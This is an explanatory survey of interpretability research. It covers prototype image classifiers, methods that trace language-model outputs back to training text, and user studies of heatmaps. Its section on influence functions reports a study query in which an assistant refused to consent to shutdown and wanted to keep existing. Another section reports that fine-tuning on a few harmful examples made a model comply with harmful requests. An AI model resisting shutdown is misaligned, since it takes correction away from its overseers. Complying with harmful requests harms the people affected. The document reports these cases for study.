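On 200 bird species, ProtoPNet's accuracy ranged from 3.5 percentage points below the corresponding ordinary network to 2.9 points above it. Unlike the neighbours in a twin system, the prototypes take part in the prediction, so their similarities are faithful to how the network calculates its class scores. The second stage chooses the displayed patches because they are close to prototypes the network has already learned, so the patches are not evidence of influence. They also do not show which property, such as colour or shape, made them similar, so *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) adds explanations of the prototypes.

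Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, show that ProtoPNet's similarities need not match what people see. They added imperceptible noise to photographs of birds so that a prototype would match a different part of the image. In one photograph, a prototype of a bird's head then matched the bird's stomach more strongly than it had matched the head. They tried this on 200 correctly classified photographs with the five most similar prototypes, and succeeded with at least one prototype for 99.5% of the photographs with a ResNet-18 and 93.0% with a ResNet-34. Training the networks to resist such noise lowered the success rates to 34.0% and 27.0% but also reduced accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

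In their other experiment, which did not involve an attack, they applied strong JPEG compression to the training images of half the species. The compression leaves traces that people barely notice, and the networks learned to use them. The ResNet-18 version was 80.2% accurate on test images compressed in the same pattern but 44.8% accurate on the original images. Similarities to the prototypes also fell sharply in the examples, although the pictures looked almost the same.

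For a compressed photograph, ProtoPNet would still have displayed a bird's head beside a similar head from the training set, without indicating that compression had contributed to the match. Randomly compressing half the training images made the similarities more stable but did not fully solve the problem. This remedy also requires developers to know about the difference in compression beforehand.

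## Tracing language model outputs to training text

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. To choose the next token, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, much as an image classifier computes a score for every class. An answer is therefore a series of outputs. For a prompt x and an answer with tokens y₁ to y_T, the usual loss is:

L = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

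The gradient of this loss with respect to the parameters is the average of the gradients for all the tokens. For the answer "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw", this average mixes what the model learned about Curie with what it learned about English grammar, so a training text that taught the model either could get a high score.

Training text also has no natural unit, so researchers may score sentences, passages or whole documents. Language models train on far more data than most image datasets contain. OLMo 2, an open language model, was trained on several trillion tokens. *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues, 2026) used a version with 1 billion parameters. Scoring 100,000 documents by influence for one prompt took about an hour on 16 graphics processors. At that rate, a billion documents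 would take more than a year.

Researchers therefore often score only a sample of the training text. Others study fine-tuning, which takes a model already trained on a large corpus (pretraining) and trains it further on a small dataset. Many use LoRA, which keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small number of new ones.

Repetition also makes tracing harder. Dozens of differently worded articles may state where Curie was born, and removing one of them would hardly change the model, just as removing one of the 300 watermarked cat photographs would hardly change the classifier.

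### Influence functions in a 52-billion-parameter model

Grosse and colleagues computed influence scores for models of several sizes. One of their queries was a conversation in which an assistant refused to consent to being shut down and said it would prefer to continue existing. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential passages shared short strings of words with the conversation but had little to do with its meaning. One described Anglican churches in America after the Revolution, which had grown used to "existing under their own authority".

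For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential passage was a scene where Hal, a spaceship's computer, learns that the crew has to leave. The next described a man close to death in a desert. These passages shared few words with the conversation but had a similar theme. Grosse and colleagues saw the same shift towards more abstract connections in programming, mathematics and transfer between languages. They also found that influence was spread over many passages, which suggests that typical outputs do not come from memorising a handful of texts.

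The scores depended heavily on word order. A passage had substantial influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. For the prompt "The capital of Poland is" and the answer "Warsaw", a passage that mentions "Warsaw, the capital of Poland" would therefore have little influence.

The passages about Hal and the desert plausibly explain the outputs, but Grosse and colleagues did not test this by retraining the model without those passages. They also searched only part of the pretraining text, so they may have missed more influential passages. The assistant that refused to shut down had also been fine-tuned, but the influence scores came from models that had only been pretrained, so the scores cannot show how much fine-tuning contributed to the refusal.

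### Matching answers to classes of training examples

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) compared influence functions with latent similarity. They used LoRA to fine-tune two 7-billion-parameter chat models, Llama 2 and Mistral, on three datasets of 1,000 examples each. The tasks were naming the emotion in a sentence (five classes), transforming a sentence in a specified way (ten classes), and solving a simple arithmetic problem (ten classes).

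The table shows how often each method's top-ranked training example came from the same class as the test example. LiSSA and DataInf approximate the inverse Hessian, while the gradient dot product leaves it out. Latent similarity compares the last layer's activations at the last token.

| Method | Emotion, Llama 2 | Emotion, Mistral | Grammar, Llama 2 | Grammar, Mistral | Arithmetic, Llama 2 | Arithmetic, Mistral |
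|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 26.7% | 43.8% | 14.0% | 54.0% | 98.0% | 94.0% |
| LiSSA | 27.2% | 43.7% | 15.0% | 54.1% | 98.0% | 94.0% |
| DataInf | 33.2% | 35.5% | 39.0% | 32.0% | 99.0% | 96.0% |
| Latent similarity | 88.5% | 92.2% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If the classes were equally large, a random choice would be right 20% of the time for emotions and 10% for grammar. Some of the gradient methods did little better than that on Llama 2.

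This is the identical-class test of Hanawa and colleagues applied to larger models, and it has the same weakness, since examples from other classes can also influence an answer. Latent similarity also had an advantage because the model has read both the question and the answer by the last token, and in the emotion task the answer names the class.

Another experiment by Li and colleagues gives better evidence against the influence functions. They fine-tuned the models on 20 harmful examples mixed with 230 harmless ones. Llama 2 then complied with 90.48% of harmful test prompts, compared with 0.48% after fine-tuning on harmless examples alone, so the harmful examples as a group caused the change.

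Latent similarity ranked a harmful training example first for 97.7% of Llama 2's harmful answers, while the best influence method did so for 7.3%. For Mistral, the figures were 96.0% and 21.2%. When Llama 2 gave instructions for insider trading, latent similarity retrieved instructions for identity theft, while DataInf, an influence method, retrieved advice on recycling paper.

Latent similarity performed worse further down the list. Of the 20 examples it ranked highest, 51.3% were harmful with Llama 2 and only 16.1% with Mistral, compared with 8% of a random selection. The experiment also cannot show which harmful examples mattered most for a particular answer.

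Li and colleagues attribute the poor performance of influence functions to errors in approximating the inverse Hessian and uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged. They also argue that the method has a more basic flaw, because a change in parameters need not correspond to a change in behaviour.

### Word matching compared with influence

BM25, a standard formula in search engines, ranks documents by the words they share with a query and does not use the language model. Let q_w and d_w be the number of times word w occurs in the query and in the document. The score is:

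Σ_w q_w · r_w · d_w / (d_w + k(1 − b + b·ℓ))

Here ℓ is the document's length divided by the average length, k and b are constants, and r_w is larger for rarer words. In a collection of 100,000 documents, r_w is 9.2 for a word that occurs in 10 documents and 0.7 for a word that occurs in half of them. Each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, and matches in long documents count for less.

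Anders and colleagues compared BM25 with influence scores from EK-FAC. They gave 100 prompts to each of six models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, and used each prompt together with the model's response as a query to rank 100,000 documents. For OLMo2-1B, the two methods shared 11% of their top 100 documents, compared with the 0.1% expected from unrelated rankings. When they left out the Hessian and used the gradient dot product, the overlap fell to 1%.

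They take this to mean that better influence estimates agree more with word matching. But BM25 scores don't depend on what the model learned, so agreeing with them does not make an influence score accurate. The Hessian may raise the overlap by reducing the scores of documents with large gradients, which would otherwise appear for many unrelated prompts. Anders and colleagues also ranked documents by the absolute value of their influence, so a document that made the response less likely could rank as high as one that made it more likely.

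Of BM25's top 100 documents, 34% were among the top 1,000 by influence, and 28% of the top 100 by influence were among BM25's top 1,000. Anders and colleagues suggest finding candidates with BM25, which takes little compute, and then refining the list with influence scores.

These figures also show that such a filter would miss many influential documents. If BM25 passed on only its top 1,000 documents, 72% of the 100 most influential would not reach the second stage. Even with the top 20,000, a fifth of the collection, about 35% would be lost. The proposed system could remove irrelevant documents from BM25's results, such as a document about the project-management method Scrum that BM25 ranked third for a question about opening locked doors, but it could not recover influential documents that use different words.

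### Twelve methods on 35 models

In November 2026, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods for Language Models*, published a broader comparison. They fine-tuned seven base models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on each of five datasets, which gave 35 models. For each one, they scored 1,000 random training documents with 12 methods:

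- four that use gradients of the loss, including an influence function
- three that use the model's own activations or attention
- two that use embeddings, vectors that a separate model computes to represent a text's meaning
- three that match words, including BM25

The rank correlation between gradient and embedding methods was reportedly negligible. Correlations between other families of methods were also low, and these results varied little between base models. The choice of method therefore affects which training documents appear important far more than the choice of base model does.

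The result is consistent with the 11% overlap that Anders and colleagues found. Their overlap covers only the top of a ranking of 100,000 documents, while a rank correlation counts every position equally. For many outputs, few or none of 1,000 randomly chosen documents may matter, in which case the correlation mostly compares how the methods order irrelevant documents.

Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two random documents another method would rank higher. A logistic regression was consistently more than 75% accurate only for methods within the same family. Between families, its accuracy exceeded 65% only for word matching paired with embeddings. They conclude that two methods can disagree about the full ranking and still agree about the relative importance of individual documents.

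This conclusion is hard to accept for random pairs. Two rankings put a share of (1 + τ)/2 of pairs in the same order, where τ is Kendall's rank correlation. An accuracy of 75% therefore requires a τ of about 0.5 or −0.5, since the regression can also learn to reverse a ranking. Schoenegger and Roth report negligible rank correlation but high predictability between gradient similarity and the influence function. Both can be true only if the two rankings are positively correlated for some test inputs and negatively correlated for others. In that case, neither could replace the other unless the user knew whether the correlation was positive or negative for a given input.

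Schoenegger and Roth read the nearest training documents in 60 comparisons to see what the methods respond to. BM25 often matched repeated phrases from prompt templates. Gradients, activations and embeddings could group texts by the kind of response, for example by putting refusals of unsafe requests beside answers about a model's knowledge cutoff. In maths and code, similar texts often shared a way of breaking a problem into steps.

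They recommend replacing a method that takes a lot of computation only with one from the same family that takes less. In Anders and colleagues' experiment, a BM25 filter would miss 72% of the influential documents, which supports this advice. Neither study retrained the model without the retrieved documents, so the studies show how much the methods disagree but not which is right.

### Removing a grammatical pattern or a fact

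In *Under the Influence*, also published in November, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) did retrain. They removed every training sentence they could find with a certain property, trained a second model on the rest, and checked whether it had failed to learn the property. They then tested whether influence functions computed on the original model, trained on all the data, could find the removed sentences.

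Their models had the GPT-2 architecture and were trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. To pass a grammar test, a model had to give a higher probability to a correct sentence, such as "The boy hurt himself", than to an incorrect one, such as "The boy hurt herself". The model trained on 5.6 billion tokens chose correctly for 86.0% of pairs with words such as "anymore" that normally need a negation. When sentences with this pattern were removed from the training text, accuracy fell by 32 points, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

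Facts were harder to remove. A model trained on Wikipedia had learned about 660 of 3,221 facts (20.5%), where a fact counted as learned if the model ranked the right answer first in three different wordings. The researchers removed the sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, and many that mentioned only the rarer part. A new model trained on the remaining text lost only 261 facts. It also gained some, perhaps because the removal weakened competing wrong answers. With Warsaw weakened, for example, the model could rank Prague first as the capital of the Czech Republic.

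Sindlinger and colleagues then used only the test sentences and facts that the full model got right and the second model got wrong. They sampled about 5 million training sentences and scored each by its influence on the correct sentence minus its influence on the incorrect one. The table gives the average share of the ten highest-scoring sentences that had the removed property, using whichever of three influence methods produced the largest average.

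| Removed property | Example | Best influence method | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there are" | "There are few cars" | 86% | lower |
| Word order in questions | "Which girls ran?" | up to 51% | about equal |
| Words that need a negation | "I'm not playing anymore" | up to 51% | lower |
| Reflexive pronouns | "The boy hurt himself" | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, Common Corpus model | Warsaw is the capital of Poland | 35% | lower |
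| Facts, Wikipedia model | Warsaw is the capital of Poland | 26% | lower |

Even the low figures for facts are far above chance. If 100 of the 5 million sentences supported a fact, a random list of ten sentences would almost never contain one of them. BM25 gets its perfect score for reflexive pronouns just by searching for the word "himself", because subtracting the score for "The boy hurt herself" cancels the words the two sentences share.

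Among the influence methods, K-FAC (EK-FAC without its eigenvalue correction) did best on all four grammatical patterns. TrackStar, which shortens the gradients and corrects them with a simpler approximation of the Hessian, did best on facts. Gradient similarity without a Hessian was consistently the weakest.

Sentences without the removed property were not necessarily mistakes. For "The boy hurt himself", a sentence such as "The boy hurt his knee" also teaches a model to match a pronoun to a boy. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a concurrent study by Dai and colleagues, who removed influential sentences that did not contain the grammatical pattern. Removing these sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of random sentences, so some of this indirect evidence affects what models learn.

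For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top ten sentences mentioned only one of the fact's two parts, and 19% mentioned both. About 22% had no finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the presence of these fragments in the top ten to scaling all gradients to the same length, which gives a single mention more weight in a very short text. Sentences that mentioned only one part may still have helped the model guess a common answer, but the study did not test this by removing them separately.

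The scores also relied on an incorrect sentence for comparison. For reflexive pronouns and words that need a negation, influence on the correct sentence alone was not enough to find the removed text. Someone tracing an ordinary answer would have to invent a suitable alternative.

### Why benchmarks disagree

BM25 finds the training text behind a fact better than gradient methods in some benchmarks and worse in others. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that these benchmarks differ in several ways at once, so nobody can tell why their results conflict. In October 2026, they published a benchmark called CATT, which changes one property of the training data at a time.

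They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on invented facts it could not have learned elsewhere. Some documents taught it that a function with a made-up name always returns a certain value. Others taught rules for sending objects to queues, for example by whether a vehicle had stalled. The test questions used a format absent from the documents teaching these facts. If N documents taught a fact, a method's score was the share of them it ranked in its top N.

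When the number of documents per function rose from 1 to 50, TRAK's score fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. When Yu and colleagues added distractors, which are documents in the same format as the question but about irrelevant functions, TRAK's score fell to almost zero and EK-FAC's also fell. The number of different facts mattered less. BM25 did well throughout, but the benchmark is unusually easy for word matching because the invented names are unique.

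Some of the fall with repetition may not be due to flaws in the methods, because the true influence of any one of 50 such documents is probably close to zero and hard to distinguish from noise.

Latent similarity did poorly on every task, although it had done very well in Li and colleagues' experiments, probably because the tests require different distinctions. Activations may easily distinguish arithmetic from grammar, or harmful instructions from harmless ones, but fail to distinguish two documents that describe different functions in the same way.

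### How irrelevant tokens dilute the score

Yu and colleagues traced much of the gradient methods' failure to individual tokens. A document's gradient is the average of its tokens' gradients, but only a few tokens may state the fact. Cross-entropy makes this worse. If the model gives the correct token a probability of p, the gradient of its cross-entropy loss is 1 − p times the gradient of the negative log-odds, −log(p/(1 − p)):

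∇(−log p) = (1 − p) ∇(−log(p/(1 − p)))

Suppose a model learned from a document that a function returns "v2", and now predicts this token with a probability of 0.99. It predicts an incidental word in the same document with a probability of 0.2. The factors are 0.01 and 0.8, so if the log-odds gradients are equally large, the incidental word counts 80 times as much as "v2". The earlier example with two parameters had the same problem, because once the model fits training example B, the gradient of the loss on B no longer shows that the model learned from it.

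Yu and colleagues therefore used log-odds gradients and averaged only the highest token scores in each document. In one test with distractors and 50 documents per function, the ordinary gradient dot product found 1% of the right documents. Keeping the top ten tokens raised this to 30%, switching to log-odds raised it to 35%, and doing both raised it to 100%. Across the benchmark, the two changes together raised the average scores of six methods by 35 to 72 percentage points.

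They also tested the changes on FTRACE-TREX, an existing benchmark of real facts, by removing the highest-ranked documents and retraining the model. When they removed the largest number of documents, accuracy fell by 8% with TRAK's usual score and by 40% with the log-odds version. Making both changes increased the drop from 7% to 23% for the gradient dot product and from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC. These results are stronger evidence than those on CATT because they measure the effect of removing the documents.

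Almost all of the improvement on FTRACE-TREX came from the log-odds gradients. Keeping only the top ten tokens changed the fall in accuracy by at most six points in either direction. The best number of tokens also varied within CATT, and someone tracing a real output could not tune that number because they would not know the right documents. The benchmark covers only one-token answers, so it does not show whether the changes help with whole paragraphs.

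### Tracing a concept or a hidden representation

Even with better token scores, the loss on an answer may not be the right thing to trace. Suppose a user asks about a cake recipe and the model replies with excessive flattery. Training texts about cakes could affect the loss as much as texts that taught the model to flatter. In *Concept Influence* (2026), Kowal and colleagues replace the gradient of the loss on the output with the gradient of a concept's activation. For a test input x and a training example z, the score is:

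∇f_v(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Both gradients are with respect to the parameters. The vector v is a direction in a layer's latent space that represents the concept, and f_v(x) measures how strongly the activations for x point in that direction. The direction can come from a probe, which is a simple classifier trained on activations, or a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, Kowal and colleagues found that the usual loss retrieves texts about general topics in the query, while the concept score retrieves the intended trait more directly.

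The user has to choose the concept in advance and find a direction that represents it. The score then explains why the concept is active, but this explains the answer only if the model uses that direction to produce the answer. If the flattery came from another part of the network, the retrieved texts could be the source of the concept but not of the reply.

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) compares hidden representations instead. Its method, representation gradient tracing, describes each token by its activations in a chosen layer and the gradient of the loss with respect to those activations. The activations represent the text so far, and the gradient shows how they would have to change to make the target output more likely. Grad-CAM also combines activations with a gradient with respect to them, but it marks regions of one input rather than comparing two texts.

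Ordinary gradient similarity depends on both a layer's input activations and its output gradient, since the gradient for the layer's weights combines them. Working with activations avoids handling a vector with one entry per parameter, but the user must choose which layer to use.

*STRIDE* (2026) looks at how training on different subsets of the data shifts a model's activations. It then searches for a few training examples that could account for the shifts. The paper reports more accurate attribution for pretraining than earlier gradient and representation methods, with about a tenth of the computation.

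Another approach trains a model on its own output and measures the effect on its loss for the training texts, rather than the reverse. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) trains two copies of a finished model on a sentence that it generated. Ten training steps make the sentence more likely in one copy, and ten make it less likely in the other. The training texts whose loss differs most between the copies count as the most influential. The method needs no separate gradient for each training text and works on whole sentences.

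They tested the method by training the model for one step on the top-ranked texts and measuring how much the sentence's probability changed, in either direction. With 20 texts from Project Gutenberg, a collection of older books, the average change was 470.7% for the method, 104.4% for BM25 and 42.8% for random texts. With 20 texts from Wikipedia, the method's average change was 76.7%, much closer to BM25's 68.3%.

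This test favours the method, because both measure how a finished model responds to a little more training. Berdoz and colleagues also retrained the Gutenberg model without the top-ranked texts. The loss on the generated sentences rose more than when they removed texts chosen by the other methods. Retraining is a better test, but they used only four sentences and a model trained on 2 million tokens.

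### Reinforcement learning

Many language models also go through reinforcement learning, in which they produce answers and training makes highly rewarded ones more likely. The training examples are then the model's own attempts, called rollouts. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) used reinforcement learning to plant a behaviour with a known cause in Qwen2.5-1.5B, then tested whether attribution methods could find the rollouts that caused it.

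Ranking training steps by gradient size, without regard to the behaviour, did 4.2 to 4.5 times as well as chance. In two of three runs, it matched or beat the best method aimed at the behaviour. A method can therefore seem to find the source of a behaviour when it only finds large updates. In all three runs, however, the gradients of the tokens that triggered the behaviour aligned with a target taken from the places where the behaviour occurred. Nautiyal recommends comparing attribution scores with simple controls such as gradient size and text fluency.

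### Systems that show users training text

Anders and colleagues describe OLMoTrace, a tool for the OLMo models that shows users training documents that share strings of words with a model's response. An index called infini-gram finds exact matches among the trillions of tokens in the training data, and BM25 ranks the documents that contain them. This is fast enough to trace a response while the user waits, even for a model with 32 billion parameters.

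An exact match proves that the words were in the training data. If the passage is long and unusual, the match is useful evidence that the model may have memorised it. But a common phrase may occur in thousands of documents, and a model can learn a fact from a text that words it differently. The OLMoTrace paper reports fairly high agreement between the tool's BM25 ranking and people's judgements of whether a document is on topic. This agreement supports using the tool as a search engine, but it does not show that the documents influenced the response.

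Madsen and colleagues built Steerling-8B, a language model that retrieves training text by similarity in meaning. Before training the model, they divided the corpus into about 11 billion chunks. A separate encoder turned each chunk into a vector of 1,024 numbers. At full precision these vectors would take up about 45 terabytes, so the researchers compressed each one from 4,096 bytes to 64. The resulting index is 808 gigabytes.

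Tracing part of a response starts with running it through Steerling-8B and averaging the model's hidden representations over all the tokens. A small network converts the average into a vector in the encoder's space, and the index returns the training chunks whose encoder vectors have the highest cosine similarity to it. Because the encoder is a separate model, two texts with similar encoder vectors may not be similar in Steerling-8B's latent space.

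Madsen and colleagues tested the index with 1,000 chunks it already contained. The original chunk was among the first ten results 96.8% of the time, so compression loses little. But the test did not measure how well the additional network converts Steerling-8B's activations, or whether the retrieved chunks affected the response. Madsen and colleagues call the method a scalable proxy for influence, not a faithful or causal account.

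## Whether heatmaps and training examples help people judge a model

Developers use heatmaps and training examples partly to help people decide when to trust a prediction. Even a faithful explanation may not help if people misread it, so researchers have tested these displays on people.

### The first Grad-CAM studies

Selvaraju and colleagues ran two experiments with workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. In the first, they took photographs with objects from exactly two classes, made a visualisation for one class at a time, and asked 43 workers which class it showed. The workers were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with Guided Backpropagation. Guessing would give about 50%, so Guided Backpropagation did not help workers identify the class, which fits its tendency to redraw the image whatever the class.

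This task measures whether people can tell which class a visualisation is for. They can do this without knowing what the network predicted or whether it was right. For example, VGG-16 called the altered picture an airliner, but a worker could have named the dog from the "boxer" heatmap without noticing the mistake.

The second experiment compared VGG-16 with AlexNet, a less accurate network. The 54 workers saw a visualisation from each and rated which network seemed more reliable on a scale from −2 to 2, with positive scores favouring VGG-16. The average score was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation. Selvaraju and colleagues conclude that their visualisations help people trust the network that generalises better.

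The study used only photographs that both networks had classified correctly, to separate the effect of the visualisations from that of the predictions. The workers therefore had no errors to catch. Most of the preference for VGG-16 also appeared with Guided Backpropagation, so it may have depended on how clear the visualisations looked. If so, people could also trust a poor network whose heatmaps look clear.

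### Accepting or rejecting a prediction

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay participants to decide whether a classifier's labels were right. Everyone saw the photograph, the label and the classifier's confidence, and one group saw nothing more. Each of the other groups also saw one of the following:

- a Grad-CAM heatmap
- a heatmap from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the pixels that give the class the highest confidence
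- a map of the most conspicuous object, made without using the classifier
- the three nearest training images from the predicted class, by Euclidean distance between activations in the last convolutional layer.

The classifier had labelled a third of the photographs correctly and a third incorrectly. The rest were adversarial examples, which it also got wrong. The table gives the participants' average accuracy.

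| Display | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Conspicuous object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Nearest training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, people shown the nearest training images judged the model's labels significantly more accurately than people shown Grad-CAM heatmaps, who did about as well as those shown only the model's confidence. On dog breeds, people shown the nearest images or Extremal Perturbation heatmaps did significantly worse than those shown only the confidence. About 67% of the labels were wrong, so rejecting every label would have been right more often than any group judging dog breeds was.

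The results changed when Nguyen and colleagues left out the adversarial examples and weighted the other photographs by how often each kind occurs in the original datasets. For dog breeds, the group shown the nearest images now scored highest, at 82.9%. A simple rule that accepts every label above a certain confidence scored 81.1%, higher than all the other groups.

Most of the displays made people accept more of the classifier's labels, which may partly explain the reversal. Accepting more labels raises people's accuracy when the classifier is usually right and lowers it when most of the labels are wrong. The high score in the realistic mix is therefore not clear evidence that people became better at spotting mistakes.

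Heatmaps also looked more useful in the realistic mix. On ImageNet, the confidence rule scored 80.8%, people who saw only the confidence scored 84.8%, and the best heatmap group scored 88.8%. But people who saw the map of the most conspicuous object also beat the rule by at least six points, although that map contained no information about the classifier. Some of the benefit may therefore come from drawing attention to the main object.

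People can visually compare an image directly with its nearest training images. When the classifier labelled a bee-eater as a lorikeet, the nearest lorikeets had a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the photograph lacked. The comparison helps less when the two classes look alike. For a mislabelled dog, the nearest images often showed an almost identical breed, which seemed to confirm the wrong label.

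All participants saw three random training images of the predicted class before each question. The nearest images therefore seem to have helped on ImageNet because they resembled the input, not just because they showed what the class looks like.

However, the nearest images are not always the best choice. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* describes a user study in which 98 people without relevant expertise judged a network's readings of handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script. Half of the 36 readings were wrong. One group saw three ordinary nearest neighbours, and the other saw three training images typical of the predicted class.

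People made correct judgements 70% of the time with the typical images and 65% with the ordinary neighbours, and took 12.9 seconds per digit instead of 15.7. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the network's mistakes as less correct with the typical images (2.49 against 2.83), but rated its correct readings about the same. This is better evidence that people caught errors than a rise or fall in all the ratings would be. The study had no group without examples, so it shows which selection worked better but not how much either helped.

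### What people infer from a heatmap

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested four kinds of explanation in 19 studies with 950 participants in total. Besides Grad-CAM and ProtoPNet, they tested BagNet, a network that adds up evidence from small patches of an image, and ProtoTree, which compares patches with prototypes in a decision tree. They hid the class names so that participants had to use the explanations instead of their own knowledge.

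In one task, participants judged whether a single prediction was correct. In another, they saw explanations for four possible classes and tried to pick the correct class, with a 25% chance of guessing right. The table gives the results for photographs of birds.

| Explanation | Believed correct predictions | Believed wrong predictions | Picked the correct class, network right | Picked the correct class, network wrong |
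|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% | – |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% | – |

Kim and colleagues attribute participants' belief in wrong predictions to confirmation bias. They had no comparison group without explanations, because a photograph without a class name would have given participants nothing to judge. So the results show that the explanations did not prevent misplaced trust, but they do not show that the explanations caused it.

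Participants may have reached Grad-CAM's 71.2% by picking the class that the network predicted. Kim and colleagues also asked them to identify the network's prediction. When the network was wrong, participants with Grad-CAM identified its prediction 53.6% of the time, but the correct class only 26.4% of the time. The heatmaps thus helped them work out what the network had predicted, but not whether it was right.

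The results for prototypes are harder to interpret. Participants' ratings of how similar two patches looked correlated at only 0.06 with ProtoTree's similarity scores, so the scores often didn't reflect what people saw as similar. But Kim and colleagues had simplified the explanations after pilot studies. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that they grouped the prototypes by class and hid the activation values, so participants could not follow the networks' actual procedure.

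### Predicting what a model will do

A heatmap may also help someone learn how a model generally behaves, even if it does not expose an individual mistake. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 1,150 participants. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's predictions, then predicted its output for seven new images. Heatmaps appeared only with the studied images, so participants had to learn a rule they could apply without heatmaps.

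Each of the three tasks used a different classifier. A husky and wolf classifier relied on the background, such as snow or grass. A leaf classifier separated two plant families that people could not easily tell apart by leaf shape. An ImageNet classifier often confused red foxes with kit foxes. Some participants saw no heatmaps, and a control group saw maps of conspicuous regions that did not depend on the model. The table gives accuracy averaged over the three rounds, calculated from the paper's results.

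| Display during learning | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No heatmap | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Control map | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Plain gradient | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| Gradient times input | 65.7% | 79.6% | 56.7% |
| Integrated Gradients | 71.1% | 83.4% | 58.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Occlusion | 74.9% | 82.6% | 55.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |

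Grad-CAM raised accuracy by 21 points for huskies and wolves, its strongest result in any of these studies. Its coarse heatmap is enough to show that a model uses the background. No method helped with foxes. On leaves, only the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients were significantly better than no heatmap, perhaps because the important details were veins and edges.

Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps fail to help people with the fox task because they show where the evidence is but not what it is. If heatmaps mark the ears of both species, people still can't tell which ear shape the model associates with which fox. Across the three tasks, heatmaps helped less when the marked regions of the two classes looked more alike. Other differences between the tasks could explain this pattern, since there were only three. But Nguyen and colleagues also found that heatmaps of dogs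 often marked a broad part of the body without showing what distinguished the breed.

A method's score on a deletion test did not predict how much it helped people. Similarly, Nguyen and colleagues found that for Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbation, localisation (how well a heatmap matched the object) had a correlation of at most 0.22 with how accurately people judged the prediction. Automated tests are still needed to check faithfulness, but they cannot replace tests with users.

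### Cues that the user does or does not suspect

The misleading cue for the husky and wolf classifier, the background, was in every picture. A cue that appears in only some pictures is easier to miss. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted such cues (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) in the training images for one class. They trained models on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs.

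To test whether a model relied on a cue, the researchers added the cue to images of other classes. They counted the model as flawed if more than 85% of the predictions changed to the class with the planted cue, and as normal if fewer than 10% did.

One study compared heatmaps with an ideal map that marked only the cue a flawed model relied on, such as a tag on an X-ray. It measured the match with the structural similarity index, on which 1 is a perfect match. It tested plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, but not Grad-CAM. For flawed models of hand X-rays, the heatmaps of tagged images scored between 0.65 and 0.81, so someone who suspected the tag and looked at the heatmap of a tagged image could see the tag marked.

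The heatmaps could also highlight the tag when the model did not use it. Heatmaps from normal models of hand X-rays scored between 0.46 and 0.61. For dogs, the plain gradient scored 0.76 with the normal models and 0.71 with the flawed ones, so a highlighted tag would not have shown which model relied on it. Adding the tag to other images, as the researchers did to confirm the flaw, is a better test. The heatmaps scored poorly on the blurred background, at most 0.35, even though the researchers knew to look for it.

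In a user study, 200 people rated how willing they would be to recommend using a dog classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers told only some participants about possible misleading cues.

The study compared three displays with a control that showed only the predictions. The displays were SmoothGrad heatmaps, training examples ranked by an influence function, and TCAV, which measures how strongly a class score depends on a concept the user names. The table gives the median ratings.

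| Display | Normal model, user not told | Flawed model, user not told | Normal model, user told | Flawed model, user told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

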